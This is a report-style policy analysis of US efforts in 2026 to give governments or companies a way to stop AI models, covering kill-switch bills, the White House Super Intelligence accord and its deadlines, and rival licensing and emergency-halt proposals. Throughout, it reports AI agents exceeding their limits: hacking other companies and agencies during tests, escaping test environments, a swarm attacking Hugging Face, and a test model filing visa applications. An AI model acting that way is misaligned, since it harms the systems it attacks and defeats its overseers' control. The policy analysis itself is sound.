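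The Senate's kill-switch bill was a separate, weaker one from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. It would have required developers to build a switch controlled by companies, not the government (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Opposition from Kennedy's own party to a bill without government control is a bad sign for a bill that includes it, though one senator's objection is weak evidence of how a full vote would go.

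Lieu's prospects in the House may improve in 2027. Democrats won control of it in November, and on 18 November they elected him chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post there. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, he will have to reintroduce it, which would give him and Moran a chance to rewrite the exclusion for testing.

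## The September 2026 "hoax" remarks and the White House accord

On 14 September 2026, two days before Rand Paul blocked the Senate's kill-switch bill, Trump wrote on social media that the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president. Fifteen days later, he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised to police themselves but did not promise that they would be able to stop a model.

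### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Trump was answering warnings from people who run AI companies. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower development of AI. He gave two main reasons, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026): AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" and causing hundreds of billions of dollars or more in damage.

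The July agents had broken into one company, partly with leaked passwords, so Amodei was describing a very large jump in a short time. But if he is right, a kill switch would be least useful in the case he fears most, because the agents would be running on millions of other people's machines. Slower development would give companies time to improve their safeguards before agents became that capable.

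That weekend, Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the idea, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He asked the government to help with international coordination. The request makes sense because a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and a country faces much the same problem. Elon Musk had also called for more government oversight. On the Monday, Microsoft published a code of conduct meant to ensure that humans control AI.

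### What Trump said on 13 and 14 September

Trump spent Sunday 13 September in Ireland, where he attended the Irish Open at his own golf course in Doonbeg and spoke with reporters at Shannon Airport before boarding Air Force One. He said "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen, according to *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026). *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* (Hagstrom, 2026) quotes him as insisting that AI would be "more good than bad". He probably said this in Ireland too, since Fox Business published the article before seven on Monday morning, Washington time. He had made a similar point to Bartiromo in April, when he said that AI had some bad aspects but mostly good ones.

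Trump's tone became much harsher in a series of social media posts on 14 September. He wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was "a HOAX". He suggested that the people calling for guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he also called a hoax, and named himself the "Hoax Buster". He wrote that "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and added that only China was happy about it.

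Trump also wrote that "the only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs" was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the United States had one "in spades". CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quotes only the words "SMART PRESIDENT" and reports his claim that the industry was already regulated. That claim was partly true, since California's frontier safety law was in force and the Commerce Department had shown in June that it could get a model taken offline. But the White House wanted Congress to override state laws like California's, and the federal review of new models was voluntary.

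In another post, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Vice President Vance had warned in Paris the year before that dominant firms may ask for safety rules because the rules benefit them. Trump argued instead that the rules would ruin the companies asking for them. If that is true, the companies' warnings deserve more weight, because people seldom invent a danger to justify rules that would bankrupt them.

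The same day, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has described the risks of AI as overblown. Huang was giving a podcast interview and put the call on speaker, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm about AI. Compton (2026), in *Trump calls Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang during summit*, reports that Trump called the fears a "hoax" on the call as well. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so a slowdown would probably hurt its sales.

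Amodei and Altman did not withdraw their warnings. Two weeks later, Amodei told reporters at the White House that "the technology has very real risks", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Altman said on CNBC that day that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". The day before, OpenAI had voluntarily halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

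### How the posts compare with the April answer

In April Trump had agreed on television that there should be a kill switch for some AI agents. The September posts do not strictly contradict this. Bartiromo had asked about criminals who use AI to hack into banks, while the September argument was mostly about AI taking over the world. Amodei had also asked for slower development, but someone could oppose any slowdown and still want a way to stop an agent that misbehaves.

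But that distinction does not remove the conflict, because Trump's wording was too broad. "All other things bad" would include an attack on a bank, and in April he had accepted that AI could probably undermine confidence in the banking system. If a president is the only control AI needs, neither a technical switch nor a law requiring one is necessary. The September remarks conflict even more clearly with his July CNBC interview, in which he said "you need some guard rails", though as few as possible.

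The statements are fairly consistent if Trump sees himself as the kill switch. He wrote on 14 September that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, much as he had told CNBC in July that the government stops a "bad player" quickly. The line Scribner quotes from the same month, that we "always have something to stop them", also fits.

This has obvious gaps as a safeguard. The June order took Fable 5 offline within hours, but it rested on a doubtful reading of export law and probably responded to a minor flaw. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI did not realise for days what they were doing, so no president could have ordered a stop in time. Trump's successor may also judge these things differently, or know less about them.

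No reporter is known to have asked Trump about the difference between his April and September remarks. Most of the September statements were posts, where reporters could not ask follow-up questions, but he also spoke to reporters in Ireland and outside the West Wing on 29 September. Without an answer, it is impossible to tell whether he had changed his mind about kill switches or had not thought about his April answer again.

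### From the posts to the accord

Pressure for action grew over the next two weeks. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all admitted that their models had hacked other firms, and even government agencies, during supposedly controlled tests. On 21 September more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called for mandatory testing and independent review of the most advanced models. The United States, Britain, China, Russia and France did not sign the declaration.

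Data centres had become a political problem for both parties in the weeks before the midterm elections because people objected to having them built nearby. When Trump met the executives, he also said they had agreed to reduce this opposition by giving money to local schools or helping lower energy costs.

Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, recounts reports by Semafor and Politico that the idea for the accord came from a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in the week before the signing. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft, and Huang helped win support among the other executives. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. All the sources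 were anonymous and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but the two outlets gave much the same account.

Zuckerberg and Musk had both spoken against the June order on early government access before Trump cancelled its first signing. Zuckerberg may have offered voluntary promises partly to make binding rules less likely. He told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not "the only thing that we will ever do".

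There is little sign that Trump had become more worried about AI. On the morning of the signing he promised to "never stifle the growth" of the technology and said the government would not support calls for guardrails. The United States and China had agreed during Xi's visit to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump played this down, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." This was nearly the opposite of the international coordination Altman had asked for. The change since mid-September was that the industry had offered Trump an accord he could sign without limiting the industry.

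Trump's advisers were divided. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had worked behind the scenes to encourage some oversight, while David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael were wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. A voluntary agreement gave each side part of what it wanted.

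### Who signed, and what they promised

More than 30 people attended a lunch at the White House on 29 September, but only six executives signed the accord with Trump: Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign. Their missing signatures matter because both companies rent out computing power on a huge scale, so they own some of the machines that would have to stop in an emergency.

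The text is under 400 words long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four "layers" that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use, including risks from hacking, biology and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls and monitoring work, and whether the company fixes the problems they find;
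- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into or use other systems "in unintended ways". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text ends with the suggestion that "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law over time. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

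The accord's coverage of training is a strength, because its controls would apply to a model like the unreleased one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The voluntary framework for early government access starts only when a model is nearly ready for launch, and the AI Kill Switch Act may not cover unreleased models.

The second layer also addresses one of the failures behind that attack: managers at OpenAI did not know the significance of what another team had noticed weeks earlier. A team whose job is to check that the company follows up such findings might have caught the mistake. That team would still need enough authority to delay a test that others in the company wanted to run.

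### Whether the companies must be able to stop a model

None of the four layers requires a company to maintain or test a shutdown mechanism, or to withdraw a dangerous model. A company could satisfy all four with no plan for stopping its agents beyond switching off whatever it could find. The accord also gives officials no power to order a stop, so there are no conditions that would trigger an order and no order for a company to appeal. No account of the accord reports any mention of a kill switch or the Fox Business interview.

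The nearest thing to a kill switch is the duty to fix problems. If an auditor found that a model was breaking into other companies' systems, the fix might well be to take it offline. But the company would decide, and it could choose a new filter or a software repair instead. A board committee would be better placed than an engineering team to insist on taking the model offline, because it can overrule the chief executive. But its members answer to shareholders, who would lose money while the model was off.

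The accord falls well short of what the AI Kill Switch Act would require, but six executives have signed it, while the bill has not become law.

### How the accord is enforced

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no new regulatory requirements, sets no penalties and has no stated mechanism for holding a company liable. The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked AFP, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" He thought the audit was the most potent part but would not stop incidents. That seems right, because an auditor typically examines what a company has already done.

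Barbry also said that voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside", particularly when calls for regulation are growing. A company that ignored a promise its chief executive had signed beside the president would give Congress a good argument for a law.

Scott Kupor, who heads the federal government's personnel office and helps lead the new AI task force, sees a stronger form of enforcement in securities law, which protects investors. Curi reports that he and other officials believe outside audits and direct reports to boards have serious consequences under that law. Once directors have a written report of a danger, they can't plausibly claim ignorance of it, and a company that misleads investors about the report may face lawsuits or penalties.

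This is a real incentive, but securities law compensates investors who were misled, so a hospital or bank attacked by an AI agent would need some other law. A company can also warn its investors about a danger without removing it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) gives an example from that week. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who had read that warning would struggle to claim they were misled.

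### Supporters and critics

Trump said the accord was "almost like a constitution, in a way", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Sacks called the meeting "the Bretton Woods of Super Intelligence", after the 1944 conference of 44 countries on postwar economic cooperation. The comparison overstates the accord, which created no institution or obligation, whereas Bretton Woods produced the International Monetary Fund and obligations on exchange rates. Sacks also wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

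The signatories were less enthusiastic about the accord. Amodei also called it "a start" and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". That description is a little unfair, since the accord calls for an independent auditor, but it fits the part about the signatories meeting to write their own standards.

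Outside experts disagreed about whether to trust the companies. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia, a computer scientist, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents, and warned that the consequences would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, said only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks.

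Kupor's main reply to critics who want a law is that it would be out of date almost at once. He told Axios that the worst course would be "to assume a static set of knowledge" and write rules based on it that have unintended consequences. This is a good argument against detailed technical limits such as Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which could easily have become a poor guide to which models are dangerous. The argument is much weaker against a duty to be able to shut a model down, because that duty would make sense however the technology developed.

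AFP described the public reaction to the accord as muted and found that social media users were most interested in the misprint "Unites States" under Trump's signature.

### The order on the term "Super Intelligence"

On the day of the signing, Trump also issued an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Trump asked Congress to write the new term into law.

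The order therefore does not change any agency's power over AI, but it makes the debate harder to follow. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. In official usage, the term now also covers ordinary products such as America.gov, the government help chatbot that Trump unveiled that morning. When an official promises to control "super intelligence", readers have to work out whether the official means a future AI or an existing product.

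### The task force and the deadlines of 3 December

Trump said on 29 September that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". In early October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the group, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. This started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI.

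That week the group's leaders warned AI companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The warning went further than anything in the accord, but the leaders had no new power to enforce it. If a company delayed a report, officials would presumably use whatever existing powers they could find, as they did against Anthropic in June.

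Michael, one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The group also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, with one part on "model control and accountability". Kill switches would fit naturally in that part. Participants did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have such a body, which can fine or expel its members. But federal law gives it that authority and a regulator supervises it, so an AI version without a law behind it would be much weaker.

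On 3 December officials met the six companies and agreed dates for carrying out the accord, which had none. The White House published the commitments that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five:

| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
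| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for its technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

The promises remain voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". But the deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has kept its promises. By January, anyone can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor. Illinois will not require audits of large frontier developers until 2028, so the accord could produce the first audits well before the law does.

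The order of the deadlines is awkward, however. Companies must hire auditors a month before they need any minimum standards for the auditors to check. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, but the companies have promised only to "aim" for that meeting. The accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish.

The content of the controls is also unsettled. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says they will "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" and ensure models do not get into other systems in unexpected ways. *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, draws on Semafor and reports that the signatories had not fully defined the "critical areas".

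The companies are writing the January standards themselves, so they could include a tested way to halt a model from systems it can't reach, but none of the five commitments requires this.

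## Other bills in Congress that would let the government stop a model

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three proposals that would go further than the White House accord by giving the Commerce Department legal authority to block a dangerous AI model. A fourth, from Senator Bernie Sanders, would ban superintelligence. None of the four had passed.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main power | Status in early December 2026 |
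|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Summary published 19 November |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Company needs approval before releasing an advanced model | Introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Commerce Secretary can refuse a release or order an emergency halt | Draft text published 2 December |
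| Superintelligence ban | Bernie Sanders (independent) | Ban on superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Unveiled in September |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the first three bills would override stronger state laws. They call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable", since the main House drafts of June and July both included preemption of state laws.

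### Refusing a release and halting a running model

The government can block a model by refusing to let a company release it or by making the company shut it down later. Only a shutdown is a kill switch in the ordinary sense. A refusal costs the company future sales, but a shutdown is more disruptive because customers lose something they already depend on, as they did when Fable 5 went offline in June.

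For open-weight models, though, refusing the release is the only reliable stop, and a power limited to shutdowns would come too late.

Blocking a model's release doesn't stop a company from running it internally. The government would have needed an order covering internal use to stop OpenAI's unreleased research model during the Hugging Face attack.

### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, the same week as the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Capitol Releases, they had spent seven weeks revising their June draft in response to comments. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists Republicans Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin and Democrat Scott Peters among the other sponsors.

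The July version contained a real kill switch. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that the Commerce Secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict its models, including those used only inside the company. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, says that the department would intervene only when a model presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". Officials could act before any deaths or damage occurred, but only if the danger was both very large and close.

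Most of the bill was about giving the government and the public more information. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a visibility bill at heart" and describes three tiers of developer. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold Biden's order used, would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A company with $50 million in revenue that had also spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to register, publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Private organisations licensed by the government would also judge whether the largest developers' frameworks were good enough to reduce catastrophic risk.

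These reports matter for the emergency power because officials can't stop a danger they don't know about. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. This gap is serious because the bill depends heavily on what companies disclose.

Trahan published a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service's *Trahan Releases Updated FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026). Hashim and colleagues list it among the bills that would let the government block dangerous models, so the emergency power seems to have survived the revision in some form. They also call it the least prescriptive of the three bills, because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

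The biggest change is that the revised bill would not override stronger state laws. The July bill would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier developers. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, although Trahan has said they are still talking. The Institute for Law & AI describes him as a longtime advocate of preemption, so Trahan may have lost her most useful Republican ally by dropping it.

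### The MONITOR Act

Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system that requires companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations, not government staff, would check the models.

Hashim and colleagues say that Schiff's bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which Conner also calls "de facto" licensing. The limited release of GPT-5.6 supports that view, but OpenAI could legally have refused to limit the release. The MONITOR Act would remove that option for companies, though it would at least put the rules in a public statute.

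A regulator that approves models before release could stop one that was already running only if it could also suspend or withdraw its approval.

In a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Schiff explained why he wanted binding rules. He argued that Congress had failed by letting social media companies regulate themselves. He thought one of the most promising ideas was to put "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, and he wanted a law requiring every company to accept them.

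### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what most people would call a kill switch. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, as Targeted News Service reported. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that a separate emergency power would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties.

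The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have caught the agents' misbehaviour before the Hugging Face attack, although its own staff saw early signs and did not prevent the attack.

Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people or companies. Hugging Face could presumably have used such a rule to seek compensation from OpenAI. Liability also gives a company a reason to stop a misbehaving model before an official notices the problem.

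The draft's most unusual provision would let CAISI, which now tests models only by agreement, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The provision reflects a worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems faster than people can check them. Dario Amodei gave a similar reason in September when he called for slower development.

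The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider the wait the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

The gap also means that, for a year and a half, the Commerce Secretary could order a halt while most of the system for judging whether a model was dangerous did not yet exist. Officials would probably have to rely on tips from competitors and a few hurried tests, much as they did when Amazon reported the jailbreak in Fable 5. Having the power early still seems better than waiting, but a mistaken order would be most likely in those first months.

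### Sanders's ban on superintelligence

Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, unveiled a bill in September to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill goes furthest in limiting what companies may build. But a ban prevents dangerous systems from being built, rather than stopping existing ones as a kill switch would.

It is hard to set the threshold for a ban on superintelligence because nobody can test a system for superintelligence before building it. A workable ban would need a limit that officials could measure earlier, such as the computing power used in training or a score on particular tests. Trump's order on the term "Super Intelligence" also makes such a ban sound much broader than its supporters probably intend.

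A separate department could combine work now divided among the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency, Homeland Security and the White House. In June, Anthropic had to deal with several of these at once. But setting up a department and hiring people who understand frontier models takes time, and the government would still need a way to stop a dangerous model in the meantime.

### A serious jailbreak that has caused no harm

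The AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident to have happened already. It would probably not apply if a researcher found a jailbreak that unlocked most of a released model's hacking ability, but nobody had used it in an attack yet.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act if a jailbreak created an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have a strong case if the method was spreading online and the model could break into power grids. If the researcher who found the jailbreak had told only the company, the risk might be catastrophic but would hardly be imminent. The jailbreak that Amazon found in Fable 5 would almost certainly not have met this standard, since weaker models could find the same flaws.

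Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator would already have approved the model. It could refuse to approve the next version until the company fixed the problem, but it would have to withdraw its existing approval to protect people from the version already online.

The phrase Jacobs uses for the SAFE AI Act, "serious and immediate danger", suggests a lower bar than catastrophe. A jailbreak that let criminals break into hospitals could meet that bar even if it could not cause a national disaster. Government evaluators could also try the jailbreak themselves, which might have settled the June argument between Anthropic and the White House within a day or two. Once the safety standards were in force, the company could also face a penalty without an emergency if the model violated one of them.

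The superintelligence ban in Sanders's bill would not apply to a model that is good at hacking but not superintelligent. Any power to stop such a model would have to come from another part of the bill or from an existing law.

Of the four, the SAFE AI Act is the most likely to get such a model offline before anyone is hurt. Its lower threshold leaves more to the Secretary's judgement, so it is also the most likely to take a model offline unnecessarily.

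### Delay, abuse of power and China

AI companies have already objected to checks much milder than a licence. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules in Trahan and Obernolte's June draft. Slow approval can also do harm by keeping better tools from defenders, as OpenAI argued about GPT-5.6.

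Maloy answers that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. That is a good reason to have a check, but it doesn't address how long the check should take. A deadline for the regulator would address that. According to a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the duties in the July FRONTIER Act depend on very large spending on AI research, so smaller firms could keep building "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape". That argument is convincing for start-ups, but it does not help the large developers whose models would have to wait.

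The fear of political abuse is harder to answer. The SAFE AI Act would give its strongest powers to the Commerce Secretary, whose June letter to Anthropic barely explained its reasons. Jacobs describes the emergency power as "targeted" and promises "due process" in her press release, but "due process" could mean a hearing within days or a court case that keeps a company's main product offline for a year.

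The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts limit this danger by leaving the checking to independent organisations. Policy Gradients praised the July FRONTIER Act for using the industry's own expertise and keeping the Commerce Department's role small. But a private checker that depends on AI companies for business may hesitate to fail a large customer. Government evaluators don't have that problem, but they answer to the president.

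Trump's most frequent objection is competition with China. It is strongest against the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth and the Sanders ban, because both would slow American developers without binding Chinese ones. It is much weaker against an emergency halt, which would affect one model at a time and only when officials could show a danger. Beyer said he wanted "an age of responsible AI innovation", which doesn't address what the United States should do if China won't slow down.

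Peters gave a more practical reply in July, when he said the FRONTIER Act would replace a patchwork of state rules with a uniform standard. Supporters of the three newer proposals can't easily make that argument, because those proposals let states set stricter rules. Jacobs presents this as an advantage, calling her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling".

### The companies, the White House and Congress

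Anthropic has been circulating its own bill. Politico published a leaked draft on 16 October, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act. He argued that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. If he is right, the draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, although Anthropic also asked for a fair process, which would limit what officials can do.

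The White House has made no publicly known response to the three newest proposals, which means little so far because two of the texts were only days old in early December. But Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House had been sceptical of putting strict requirements on companies, and Trump's September posts were far more hostile. If he vetoed a bill, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

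The sponsors cite the events of 2026 as their reasons for acting. Trahan said the announcement of Mythos moved her to act, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Schiff wrote about developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents", and Jacobs wrote about models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The press release for the SAFE AI outline does not mention Trump or his answer on Fox Business.

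Congress is taking more interest in AI. In mid-September, Bullis counted dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Solender reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI legislation (*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). But Nix found little agreement on what to do (*The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, 2026), and Stanciuc reported that none of the Senate's main AI bills, including the Sanders ban, was advancing.

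Like Lieu, Schiff would have to reintroduce his bill when the new Congress starts in January, only a month after he first introduced it. The change of Congress sets the SAFE AI Act back less, because it is still a draft and its sponsors are asking for comments. The Democrats' new majority in the House should make it easier to get a hearing for either Trahan's bill or the SAFE AI Act. Passing one would be harder, because Trump would have to sign it and a single Republican sponsor is little support to start with.
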